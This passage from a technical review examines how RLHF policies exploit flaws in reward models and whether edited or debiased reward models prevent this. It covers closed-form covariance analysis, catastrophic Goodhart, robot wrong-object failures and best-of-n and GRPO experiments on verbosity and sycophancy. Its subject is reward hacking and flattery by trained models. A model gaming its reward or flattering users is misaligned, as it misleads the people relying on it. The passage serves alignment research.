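Clipping keeps only the larger of the reward differences for correctness and hedging. Under the first reward, the difference for correctness is larger, so the incentive to hedge disappears. Under the second, the difference for hedging is larger, so a correct answer no longer earns anything extra. Discretisation gives correctness and hedging equal weight under the second reward. This is still a fault, but the policy continues to gain from correct answers.

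Viswanathan and colleagues also trained policies with GRPO on four existing reward models, at two strengths of KL penalty and with three runs of each. In 24 comparisons on instruction-following and maths benchmarks, they found 10 clear gains from discretisation and no clear losses. At least one large drop did not count as a clear loss because scores varied too much between runs. With the reward model Skywork V2 at the higher penalty, one run broke down, which widened the spread and lowered the average score on the MATH benchmark from 51.6 to 33.4.

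These comparisons also use equal KL penalties. Discretisation can reduce drift even under GRPO, because a group of tied responses produces no reward signal while the KL penalty still pulls the policy back. The MATH results for the reward model GRM suggest that this reduced drift matters. At a penalty of 0.01, discretisation raised the score from 39.5 to 45.9. Raising the penalty to 0.05 helped more, taking the score to 48.5 with the raw reward, and discretisation then added only half a point.

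## Why a corrected reward can fail once a policy is optimised against it

Optimisation changes how common each kind of response is, so an edit that balances the rewards over existing responses can leave them unbalanced over the optimised policy's responses. We can calculate how this happens using the closed form of the KL-penalised optimum.

### How fast an attribute grows

Let η = 1/β be the optimisation pressure, so that a weaker KL penalty means a larger η. The best policy is then

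π_η(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(η·r(x, y)) / Z(η).

Let a(y) be the amount of an attribute in a response, such as its word count, or 1 for a flattering response and 0 for any other. Its average under the policy is

E_η[a] = Σ a(y)·π_ref(y|x)·exp(η·r(x, y)) / Z(η).

Differentiating the numerator with respect to η multiplies each term by r, and the derivative of log Z(η) is E_η[r]. The quotient rule therefore gives

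dE_η[a]/dη = E_η[a·r] − E_η[a]·E_η[r] = Cov_η(a, r).

At every pressure, the average of the attribute changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward among the current policy's responses to the prompt. An edit that brings this covariance to zero among the reference policy's responses guarantees a rate of zero only at η = 0. Differentiating once more gives the next term:

E_η[a] = E_0[a] + η·Cov_0(a, r) + (η²/2)·Cov_0(a, (r − r̄)²) + …

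Here r̄ is the average reward under the reference policy. The edit removes the term in η, which dominates when optimisation is weak. The term in η² remains if responses with more of the attribute tend to have rewards further from the average, in either direction. If a share p of responses have the attribute, the rest lack it, and both groups have the same average reward, this term is (η²/2)·p(1 − p) times the difference between the groups' reward variances.

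Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the exact change at any pressure:

E_η[a] − E_0[a] = Cov_0(a, exp(η·r)) / Z(η).

To leave the attribute's average unchanged at a given η, an edit must therefore make the attribute's covariance with exp(η·r) zero, rather than its covariance with r. When η is large, exp(η·r) depends mostly on the highest rewards, so a few rare responses can determine whether the attribute grows or shrinks. The result holds for any bounded attribute but assumes that training reaches the exact optimum.

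If the attribute and the reward follow a joint normal distribution, the attribute's average changes by exactly η·Cov_0(a, r), so if the covariance is zero at the start, the average stays the same at any optimisation pressure. With other distributions, the average can change even if the initial covariance is zero, for example when rewards vary more within some groups of responses than within others.

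### An uncorrelated attribute that still grows

Suppose a prompt has four equally likely responses. Two are short and have a reward of 0. The other two are long, one with a reward of −1 and one with a reward of +1. The average reward is 0 for both lengths, so length and reward are uncorrelated, and a test on these responses would show no length bias.

At pressure η, each short response has weight 1, and the long ones have weights e^(−η) and e^η. The share of long responses is therefore

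(e^η + e^(−η)) / (2 + e^η + e^(−η)).

At η = 1 this is 3.09/5.09, or 61%. The table also gives the covariance between reward and length (counting long as 1 and short as 0) under the optimised policy, and its KL divergence from the reference policy:

| Pressure η | Long responses | Covariance of length and reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 61% | 0.18 | 0.22 |
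| 2 | 79% | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 91% | 0.08 | 1.00 |

The second-order term is η²/8, because p is 1/2 and the reward variances are 1 and 0. At η = 0.1, the predicted rise is about 0.1 percentage points, which is too small to notice. At η = 1, it is 12.5 points, close to the actual rise of 10.7.

Best-of-n behaves similarly. It returns a long response if at least one draw has a reward of +1, or if every draw has a reward of −1, so the probability of a long response is 1 − (3/4)^n + (1/4)^n. This is still 50% for best-of-2, but rises to 69% for best-of-4 and 99% for best-of-16.

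The growth in length is justified if the long response with a reward of +1 really is the best of the four. But if that reward comes from an error, the policy will still learn to choose the response, and an average over all long responses won't have revealed the error.

A penalty on long responses could hold their share at 50%. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest such penalty for an attribute that is either present or absent. In this example it is log((e^η + e^(−η))/2)/η, which is 0.43 at η = 1, 0.66 at η = 2 and 0.77 at η = 3. A penalty chosen for one pressure is therefore too weak at a higher pressure and stronger than needed at a lower one. They also assume a detector that identifies the attribute without error. They warn that a real detector is prone to distribution shift, and that a policy optimised against it may exploit its mistakes. They leave testing the minimal penalty to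 future work.

### How closely training follows the formula

Shapira and colleagues tested whether optimisation makes sycophancy more or less common, using unmodified reward models and prompts in which the user held a false belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

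Reinforcement learning updates the policy in steps and may never reach the optimum, but a covariance also describes the change at each step. Let ω be a response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. For any attribute a that depends only on the text, the average changes by exactly Cov(ω, a). Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) point out in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* that this is part of the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to describe how selection changes the average of a trait.

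A small language model was trained with GRPO on four-option arithmetic questions that included another person's suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. In a separate test, models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion, but those trained with suggestions that were right 10% or 25% of the time did not. With four options, a suggestion that is right 25% of the time gives no information, so following it earns no extra reward. The summed covariances were within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

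This agreement is of limited use to a developer, because calculating ω requires the policy from after the update. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way of accounting for changes and don't claim that it forecasts a training run. In a second experiment, they tracked 15 sparse-autoencoder features in a policy as it learned to solve maths problems. Generally, features that correlated positively with the reward before training became more active, and those that correlated negatively became less active. Most of this change happened within three to five updates, although the policy's accuracy kept improving afterwards. The initial correlation indicated the direction of the early change but was a poor guide to its size.

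The closed form also treats every prompt separately, whereas a real policy uses the same network for all of them. In the arithmetic experiment, the policy learned to follow suggestions on questions where doing so usually increased the reward, and it kept following them on questions where they were wrong. A developer could remove an attribute's covariance with the reward on one kind of prompt and still see the attribute increase there because of what the policy learned on another kind.

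Another difference, identified in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), is that the closed form preserves the relative probabilities of two responses with equal rewards, while plain policy-gradient training can change them. When training on a single prompt, if both responses have a reward of 1, log(π₁/π₂) changes at the rate (π₁ − π₂)(1 − J), where π₁ and π₂ are their probabilities and J is the policy's average reward. The more common response therefore becomes relatively more likely until J reaches 1. An attribute can spread this way because it was common at the start, even if the reward gives it no advantage.

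### When the attribute survives the edit

A projection makes the edited head w′ perpendicular to the attribute's direction p, so moving a hidden state along p no longer changes its score. The policy's responses can still move along p. If Σ_η is the covariance matrix of the hidden states under the current policy, their average position along p changes at the rate

p·Σ_η·w′,

which can differ from zero even when p·w′ is zero. This happens when the head rewards something that tends to accompany the attribute, such as detail in long answers. BiasReducer's covariance edit corrects for this, but it uses a covariance estimated from one set of responses, and that covariance changes as the policy does.

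An invented example shows how the attribute can return in another form. Suppose answers become long in two ways, by repeating themselves or by adding lists. Repetition raises the first number in the hidden state by 1, lists raise the second by 1, and the head is w = (1, 1), so both add 1 to the reward. Half of the reference policy's answers are long, and 95% of those are repetitive. The average difference between long and short answers is then (0.95, 0.05), and projecting out this direction gives

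w′ = (−0.05, 0.94).

Long answers no longer have an advantage on average, because the many repetitive ones lose 0.05 each and the few with lists gain 0.94. The edit has removed the advantage of repetition but left almost the whole bonus for lists. Under the closed form, long answers with lists rise from 2.5% of all answers to 32% at η = 3 and 76% at η = 5. Long answers of both kinds together rise from 50% to 62% and 86% at the same values of η.

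Fein and colleagues still found traces of length in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B after removing one direction, which suggests that something like this could occur. However, their test doesn't show whether the head gives those traces any weight.

A similar failure could occur if the policy writes responses whose hidden states lie far from those used to fit the edit. The layers below the reward model's head are nonlinear, so a direction that tracks length between 100 and 400 words may not track it at 2,000. This argument is based on how the networks work, and how much it matters in practice is an empirical question. A finished reward model's weights stay fixed, so the same response always produces the same hidden state. A policy's representation of a concept, however, may rotate as its weights change, a problem that Soubki and colleagues avoided by freezing the layers they measured.

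The data used to fit the edit may omit the responses that matter most because they are too rare. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) found that reward-hacking policies usually reached behaviour that the starting policy almost never produced, and that had a high proxy reward but a low true reward. In a traffic simulation, for example, cars stopped indefinitely on motorway on-ramps, which human drivers hardly ever do.

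KL divergence is not very sensitive to large increases in the probability of a rare response. If a response's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.1 and the others shrink in proportion, the KL divergence is only 0.37 nats. *Correlated Proxies* instead uses the chi-squared divergence, the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1 under the new policy, to derive a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. In the same example the chi-squared divergence is 9.8, because it weights the hundredfold increase much more heavily.

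### When the policy turns to another flaw

Removing one attribute from the reward can also make the others increase more during training. Suppose the reward is the sum of three independent parts, for length, flattery and quality, each with the same normal distribution. If a developer removes the length part and keeps the same KL penalty, flattery grows as much as before. If the developer trains to the same KL divergence as before, the pressure η must rise by a factor of √(3/2), and flattery and quality both grow 22% more. An edit that leaves other flaws in place can therefore still be worthwhile, because the policy also gains more quality at the same KL divergence.

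In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked whether leaving terms out of a reward could make it completely safe to optimise. They call a proxy unhackable if increasing its expected value can never decrease the expected true reward. If any stochastic policy is allowed, two rewards that rank policies differently meet this condition only if one of them is constant.

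Expected reward is linear in how often the policy produces each outcome, so a reward for accuracy that leaves out clarity, for example, increases when a policy gives up a lot of clarity for slightly more accuracy. This linearity rules out a perfect guarantee for nearly every modified reward, but the condition for such a guarantee is very strict. A proxy fails it if any change of policy would raise the proxy and lower the true reward, however unlikely training is to make that change. Skalse and colleagues therefore give no reason to prefer the original reward to the edited one.

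### Rare responses with large errors

A low average error on a test set offers little protection against a rare response with a mistakenly high score. Suppose a reward model mistakenly gives one response in a million a reward of 20 and correctly gives the rest 0. The mistake adds 0.00002 to the average error. At η = 1, the closed form multiplies that response's weight by e^20, or about 485 million, so it makes up 99.8% of the optimised policy's output. Fluri and colleagues (2025) make the general point that low prediction error in a reward model does not guarantee low regret after optimisation, where regret is the shortfall in true reward from the best achievable policy.

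Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied the case where such errors have no upper limit. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the response's true value and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0.

Their first result assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text and is heavy-tailed with a finite average under the reference policy. It doesn't assume that the error is independent of the true value. Under these conditions, for any target average reward and any KL divergence limit above zero, some policy reaches the target while staying within the limit. The proof constructs this policy by making extremely high rewards slightly more common.

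For example, suppose the average reward is zero and the probability of a reward above x is 1/x³ for large x. Raising the probability of rewards above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred increases the average reward by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Raising the probability of rewards above 100,000 to one in 10,000 gives the same increase with a divergence of only 0.0024 nats. If V is light-tailed, such a small divergence leaves its average almost unchanged, so nearly all the increase in reward is error. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

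The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. A policy that learns from its own samples would have to produce a one-in-a-billion response before training could reinforce it. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow, in which case the true value might also improve.

They also show that if the error X is light-tailed and independent of the true value V, the average of V grows without limit as the KL penalty shrinks towards zero, provided V has no upper limit. Since exp(ηU) equals exp(ηV)·exp(ηX), independence means that the optimum reweights V exactly as if there were no error. This argument needs exp(ηX) to have a finite average at every η, which is slightly stronger than the theorem's condition. An error with an exponential tail counts as light-tailed but does not meet this stronger condition.

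It is hard to defend the assumption that a reward model's error is independent of the true value V, and the weaker condition that the error averages zero at every value of V isn't enough. Kwa and colleagues give an example that meets the weaker condition, in which V follows a standard normal distribution and the error is zero except when V lies between −1 and 1, where it is noisy. The highest rewards then come almost entirely from responses in that range with large positive errors. They state that the average of V among the selected responses returns to 0 as the reward threshold rises. It should approach 1, because the noisy responses with V near 1 need the smallest errors to reach the threshold. Either way, the true value stops improving while the reward keeps rising. As in the four-response example, the cause is that the spread in reward differs between kinds of response.

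To see whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed rewards, the researchers tested a 1.4-billion-parameter model and Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's rewards for 16,000 sequences written by a chat model looked roughly normal. For random strings of tokens, the smaller model's rewards also looked normal, while Starling's were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring token sequences found one with a reward about 1.9 above average, but it was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only 0.02.

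These results make catastrophic Goodhart unlikely for the two models, although the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. Both models were unmodified, and an edit could thin or extend the tail of the reward distribution, for instance by removing a direction that had lowered some extreme scores.

### A covariance check before training

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied the covariance rule to robots instead of language models, using it to predict failures before training. Their reward models score camera images of a robot against a written instruction. In one simulated task, the robot had to open a cabinet's middle drawer, and a "wrong-object failure" meant that it pulled the upper drawer further open instead.

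Five training runs against a reward model called Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-object failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's own measure of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.6. The usual checks would not have revealed the problem, because success was rising and Robometer separated the starting policy's successes from its failures with an AUC of 0.85. But most of those failures were clumsy attempts with low scores. The AUC for separating successes from wrong-object failures alone was 0.54, close to chance.

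For a behaviour that occurs in a share p of executions, the covariance with the reward is p times the gap between its average reward and the overall average. Luo and colleagues therefore ran the starting policy, labelled the outcomes, and flagged the reward if wrong-object failures had a higher average reward than the executions they would replace. On the drawer task, they compared these failures with all executions. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block but could stack a decoy cube instead. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so decoy stacks replaced target stacks, and they compared decoy stacks only with successful ones.

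| Task and reward | Average reward, wrong-object failures | Average reward, competing executions | Predicted to rise? | Wrong-object rate before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Yes | 14%, 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | 14%, 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer's published training recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Yes | 14%, 25% |
| Drawer, Robometer, another starting policy | 0.70 | 0.34 | Yes | 17%, 20% |
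| Drawer, re-rendered Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | No | 14%, 16% |
| Stacking, target first, similar decoy | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | 20%, 69% |
| Stacking, target second, similar decoy | 0.52 | 0.73 | No | 18%, 0% |
| Stacking, target first, two decoy colours | about 0.45 | 0.67 | No | 18%, 0% |
| Stacking, re-rendered Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | No | 20%, 0% |

The prediction held in all nine studies when judged against training on the true outcome. In the re-rendered drawer study, for instance, the small rise matched the rise under the true outcome. Luo and colleagues made seven of the predictions before training and the other two, for Robometer with the original drawer images, afterwards. The nine studies cover only two tasks and three starting policies, so they are not nine independent tests.

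The predictions also depended on choosing the right comparison. In the stacking studies with the target second and with two decoy colours, decoy stacks scored above the average of all executions (0.34 and 0.30), so the rule from the drawer task would have wrongly flagged both. Luo and colleagues fixed their comparison before training, but to do so they had to understand how the policy chose a cube. With a language model, it is less obvious which responses a flattering answer should be compared with.

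They tested the size of the effect in a simpler set-up where the policy could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences. Across 26 settings, the predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89. The predictions used the full exponential formula and the reward gain that training reached, so a developer could not have made them in advance. The starting covariance alone had a correlation of 0.80 with the measured change on the drawer task with Robometer, but over only five runs. Stronger optimisation in this set-up also produced the familiar kind of over-optimisation. In one GRPO run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 trials, and successes fell from 12 to 4.

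Some attempted corrections failed. One subtracted each execution's score under an instruction naming the upper drawer from its score under the real instruction, which should have cancelled credit for opening just any drawer. The subtracted reward ranked a success above a wrong-object failure only 19% of the time, compared with 58% for the original reward on the same executions. Successes averaged 0.75 under the upper-drawer instruction and 0.68 under the real one, while wrong-object failures scored slightly lower under the upper-drawer instruction, so the subtraction penalised successes. Another correction gave no reward if any object not named in the instruction moved more than a millimetre. Successful attempts usually nudged another drawer, and training on this reward cut successes from 88 to 25 of 512.

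The re-rendered reward in the table was the correction that worked. After each execution, the simulator returned the objects that the instruction didn't name to their starting positions and rendered the images again for Robometer to score. Training on a control reward, which used re-rendered images with nothing moved back, still increased wrong-object failures. On a physical robot, policies trained in simulation on the original Robometer reward had wrong-object failures in 24.2% of 120 trials, compared with 10.8% for those trained on the re-rendered reward and 8.3% for the starting policy. Re-rendering works because a simulator can move one drawer without changing anything else in the scene. A developer can't reset the length of an answer in the same way, because shortening it also changes the content that the reward model scores.

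## Results of optimising against modified rewards

Most tests of modified reward models use responses that nobody has optimised. Fein and colleagues and Liu and colleagues also used their edited reward models to choose among many responses from a policy, and Liu and colleagues trained two policies against one of theirs. Li and colleagues trained policies against a reward model built to ignore length. The modified rewards usually did somewhat better than the originals, but several of the average gains come mostly from a single reward model or benchmark.

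### Selecting from 64 responses

Fein and colleagues used a small policy, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to generate 64 responses to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts and 807 GSM8K questions. They then selected one response per prompt with each of five reward models in three versions: unmodified, with the length direction projected out, and with the length calibration of Huang and colleagues. The length-adjusted win rates below compare each modified model's selections with those of the unmodified model, so 50% means no difference. All figures are percentages.

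| Reward model | AlpacaEval win rate, projection | AlpacaEval win rate, calibration | GSM8K accuracy, unmodified | GSM8K accuracy, projection | GSM8K accuracy, calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 54.4 | 50.4 | 32.8 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 46.2 | 48.7 | 71.5 | 71.3 | 67.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.5 | 50.1 | 68.3 | 68.5 | 68.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 51.7 | 48.2 | 71.9 | 71.9 | 71.3 |
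| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 51.8 | 51.2 | 65.8 | 65.7 | 66.2 |
| Mean | 51.1 | 49.7 | 62.1 | 62.8 | 61.2 |

On GSM8K, the projection raised mean accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Almost all of this gain came from DeBERTa, which improved by 3.6 points, while the other four reward models moved by 0.2 points or less. DeBERTa was also the only one with much of a length preference. Its within-prompt correlation between reward and length was 0.297, and the others' ranged from −0.024 to 0.030. GSM8K therefore tests the benefit of removing a length preference in only one reward model, and shows that the projection did little harm to the other four.

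We can estimate how much these correlations affect selection. The highest of 64 draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. If reward and length follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the selected response is therefore about 2.3ρ standard deviations longer than the average response to that prompt. For DeBERTa on GSM8K, this difference is 0.7 standard deviations before the projection and almost nothing after it. On AlpacaEval, the projection reduced the average size of the correlation from 0.10 to 0.04, which shrinks the estimated length difference from about a quarter of a standard deviation to less than a tenth. The calibration overcorrected for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, leaving a correlation of −0.228 that would make the selected responses half a standard deviation shorter than average. Fein and colleagues don't report the actual lengths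 of the selected responses.

A correlation closer to zero did not reliably mean better picks. On GSM8K, the calibration raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's correlation from 0.030 to 0.146, and its accuracy fell by 3.6 points. But it also raised Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation from 0.022 to 0.112, and that model's accuracy stayed the same. On AlpacaEval, the projection moved AllenAI-Llama-8B's correlation closer to zero, from −0.061 to −0.011, but the win rate was only 46.2%. The win rate adjusts for length, so such a small change in length is unlikely to explain a loss of nearly four points. The projection probably removed something useful along with length. An earlier length edit, with a different probe, had lowered the same model's RewardBench 2 score by two points.

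Fein and colleagues mark nine of the ten AlpacaEval win rates as significantly different from 50%, including DeBERTa's 50.43% with calibration, which is hard to believe. If the judge chose a clear winner on each of the 512 prompts, the standard error would be about 2.2 points. It would be smaller if both versions often picked the same response, but a lead of 0.43 points would be significant only if they picked different responses on about five prompts. The tests used the standard error that AlpacaEval reports, which may cover only part of the uncertainty in a length-adjusted win rate. With a standard error of 2.2 points, even DeBERTa's 54.4% is borderline.

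The GSM8K results are easier to check. DeBERTa's gain is 29 more correct answers out of 807. This is a net gain, since some questions will have changed from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. By the usual test for paired results, it exceeds two standard errors if fewer than about 210 questions changed in either direction, but Fein and colleagues don't report how many did.

These tests also involve little distribution shift. For each dataset, the researchers fitted the projection and the calibration on separate prompts from that dataset. For the AlpacaEval probe, they used responses from the same 1-billion-parameter policy. They therefore tested the edit on new prompts but on similar kinds of responses. They also used only one value of n, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 3.2 nats, so the results can't show whether the benefit grows or shrinks with stronger selection.

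### Selecting from up to 256 responses

Liu and colleagues varied the strength of selection. They used BiasReducer to edit the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, then had the original and edited versions choose from the same sets of 16, 64 and 256 responses. The responses came from two policies, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They had already chosen the edits on separate prompts and did not change them during the test. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, rated the quality of each selected response from 1 to 10 and judged whether it was unnecessarily verbose. These are the results for the version of BiasReducer that combines several edits:

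| Policy | n | Quality, original | Quality, edited | Verbose, original | Verbose, edited | Words, original | Words, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 4.84 | 4.97 | 65% | 55% | 246 | 221 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64 | 4.82 | 4.85 | 64% | 55% | 253 | 220 |
| Qwen3-4B | 256 | 4.96 | 4.97 | 65% | 59% | 265 | 228 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16 | 4.16 | 4.39 | 70% | 57% | 263 | 225 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64 | 4.54 | 4.58 | 72% | 57% | 263 | 218 |
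| Llama-3.2-3B | 256 | 4.43 | 4.49 | 74% | 62% | 267 | 225 |

Selecting with the edited reward gave shorter responses at every n, and the judge rated fewer of them verbose. Quality was slightly higher in all six comparisons, but the differences at n = 64 and n = 256 are tiny. The scores also fluctuate by more than these differences for no obvious reason. With the original reward, for instance, quality for the Llama policy rose by 0.38 between n = 16 and n = 64 and then fell by 0.11. The safest reading is that the edit reduced verbosity without visibly lowering quality.

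From n = 16 to n = 256, verbosity under the edited reward rose by four points for Qwen3-4B and five for Llama-3.2-3B. With the single-edit version of BiasReducer, it rose by three and five points respectively. This could be an early sign that stronger selection picks out verbose responses that the edited reward still scores highly. For Qwen3-4B, the edit's advantage over the original reward also shrank, from ten points to six. For Llama-3.2-3B, the advantage hardly changed, because verbosity rose by four points under the original reward too.

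Liu and colleagues don't state how many prompts they used, so we can't calculate the sampling error. If they used 100, as in their training test, the standard error of each verbosity figure would be about five points, as large as the increases. For an increase of four or five points to exceed two standard errors, they would have needed roughly 1,000 prompts, or fewer if verdicts on the same prompt tend to agree. The results for the two versions of BiasReducer are not independent, because both versions select from the same responses and share some of their edits.

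The results also lack a figure for n = 1, the average response without selection. That baseline would show how much selection improved quality and whether selecting with the edited reward still led to wordier responses than the policy normally writes.

The choice of reward model probably made the edit look more useful than it would usually be. Of the five reward models in the paper, RM-Mistral-7B had the lowest accuracy on Arena-StyleConflict before editing, at 20.3%, and gained the most, reaching 56.1%. The prompts in the selection test came from the same collection of chatbot conversations as that benchmark. An edit would have less to correct in a reward model that was less biased towards long, formatted answers.

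### Training two policies with GRPO

Liu and colleagues then trained the same two policies with GRPO. Each policy went through 80 rounds of training with the original RM-Mistral-7B reward and, separately, 80 rounds with the edited reward. The two runs had the same starting point, prompts, KL penalty and schedule. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the final policies' responses to 100 prompts that the researchers had kept out of training:

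| Policy | Training reward | Quality | Verbose | Sycophantic | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (starting policy) | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (starting policy) | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

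Training Qwen3-4B on the original reward raised the share of verbose responses by 21 points, compared with five points for the edited reward. For Llama-3.2-3B, the original reward raised the share by four points and the edited reward lowered it by 11. Compared with the original reward, the edited reward led to less sycophancy in both policies, higher quality in Qwen3-4B and the same quality in Llama-3.2-3B.

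On its own, the Qwen3-4B result could mean that the edited reward simply moved the policy less, since verbosity and word count both stayed closer to their starting values than under the original reward. The two runs had the same KL penalty, but Liu and colleagues don't report the KL divergence that either reached. The Llama-3.2-3B result is more informative because verbosity moved in opposite directions under the two rewards, which a smaller shift in the policy can't explain.

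BiasReducer probably imposed a length penalty on this reward model by choosing an edit strength above 1. On Arena-StyleConflict, a single edit to RM-Mistral-7B raised accuracy by 21.5 points at strength 1 and by 31.4 points at the strength BiasReducer chose. If the edit used in training was similar, the policy had a direct incentive to write shorter responses than before. This may be welcome when two-thirds of the starting policy's responses are already verbose, but penalising length is different from removing its influence on the reward.

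Training with the original reward improved quality by only 0.05 points for Qwen3-4B and 0.17 for Llama-3.2-3B on a ten-point scale, which makes the experiment a weak test of over-optimisation. Liu and colleagues report results only for the final round, so we can't tell whether quality peaked at round 30 and fell back by round 80, or never changed. We also can't tell whether stopping the original run early would have given the same quality and verbosity as the edited reward.

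The quality scores also partly depend on verbosity. The judge was instructed not to reward length, but the same instructions described a 5 or 6 response as one where something notable is "missing, wrong, or padded", and a 3 or 4 response as possibly "mostly filler". A policy that pads less should therefore score a little higher on quality even if its content is no better. Human judges, or a second AI judge with different instructions, would have helped check this.

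The judge also checked responses for unsupported confidence, but the results tables don't include this. Confidence is one of the attributes BiasReducer can edit, and a policy that no longer gains from padding might start to sound more certain instead. Liu and colleagues also claim that the edit reduced sycophancy in best-of-n selection, but for that setting they report only quality, verbosity and word count.

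### How much 100 prompts can show

For two percentages p₁ and p₂, each measured on 100 responses, the standard error of the difference is

√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / 100].

This gives the following rough errors for the comparison between the original and edited rewards, in percentage points:

| Measure | Policy | Reduction with edited reward | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Qwen3-4B | 16 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
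| Verbosity | Llama-3.2-3B | 15 | 6.8 | 2.2 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen3-4B | 4 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.2-3B | 8 | 3.6 | 2.2 |

The reductions in verbosity are probably real for these particular trained policies. Each is more than twice its standard error, and their average is about three times its standard error. The size of the effect is much less certain, with a 95% interval for Qwen3-4B of about 3 to 29 points. The true standard errors may be somewhat smaller, because the formula treats the two sets of responses as independent even though both policies answered the same prompts.

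The evidence on sycophancy is weaker, with 11 sycophantic responses against three for Llama-3.2-3B and eight against four for Qwen3-4B. These counts are so low that most of the effect would disappear if the judge classified a few responses differently. Only 6% of the starting policies' responses were sycophantic, so few of the prompts may have given the policy a reason to flatter the user. Testing with prompts in which the user states a false belief would produce more cases.

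Liu and colleagues do not report the spread of the quality scores. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 2, the difference between two averages over 100 responses would have a standard error of about 0.28, which is larger than the 0.24 gain for Qwen3-4B. They would have needed about 550 prompts for a gain of that size to equal two standard errors. A quality loss of a few tenths of a point for Llama-3.2-3B could also easily have gone unnoticed.

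These calculations account only for the choice of test prompts. Training is also random, so a run with a different seed could end with a different level of verbosity. In the discretisation experiments of Viswanathan and colleagues, one failed run out of three distorted an average score. Liu and colleagues report no repeated GRPO runs for any combination of policy and reward, so the evidence comes from two pairs of runs that share one reward model and one judge. More test prompts would narrow the intervals for those runs but would not show whether the result holds for other seeds or reward models.

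### Reward models debiased during training

Developers can also design a reward model to exclude an attribute from the start. ODIN (2024) trains two heads on one reward model, one for quality and one for length. Developers discard the length head before PPO, so the policy receives only the quality score. Training this way takes more computation than editing a finished head, but the layers below the heads can adapt to make length and quality easier to separate.

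Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, point out that ODIN and similar methods require developers to name the unwanted attribute in advance. Their method, CausalRM, is designed to avoid this by converting the hidden state into two sets of numbers, one meant to hold whatever determines quality and the other everything else. The reward head receives only the first set. A second head is trained to predict people's preferences from the second set, and training also alters the network to make those predictions fail. The two sets together must still contain enough information to reconstruct the hidden state.

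Yang and colleagues report better policies after PPO on mathematics and dialogue, and less sensitivity to length and sycophancy. Why the method should reduce this sensitivity is not obvious. If longer answers usually won in the training data, length helps to predict preferences. The second head could then use it, so training would push length out of the second set, while the ordinary preference loss would draw it into the first. The objective gives the network no signal that length predicts preferences for the wrong reason. The method does limit how much information the first set can hold, which should remove attributes that add nothing to the prediction, but it would keep a shortcut that improves the prediction.

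Li and colleagues give fuller results for DIR, their debiasing method based on mutual information. They trained the reward model on 80,000 preference pairs and then used PPO to train two policies on 20,000 prompts. They compared the results with those from several other reward models. These are the mean scores over nine benchmarks, including mathematics, coding, trivia and following instructions:

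| Reward used in PPO | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OpenRLHF-Llama3-8B-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| "Base" | 62.83 | 55.68 |
| Skywork's public reward model | 63.31 | 56.94 |
| Length penalty | 61.36 | 56.54 |
| ALBM, another length-debiased reward model | 63.92 | 57.72 |
| DIR | 66.20 | 59.25 |

Li and colleagues don't make clear whether "Base" is the policy before PPO or a policy trained on an ordinary reward model, so the comparison with Skywork's model is easier to interpret. DIR leads Skywork's model by 2.9 and 2.3 points.

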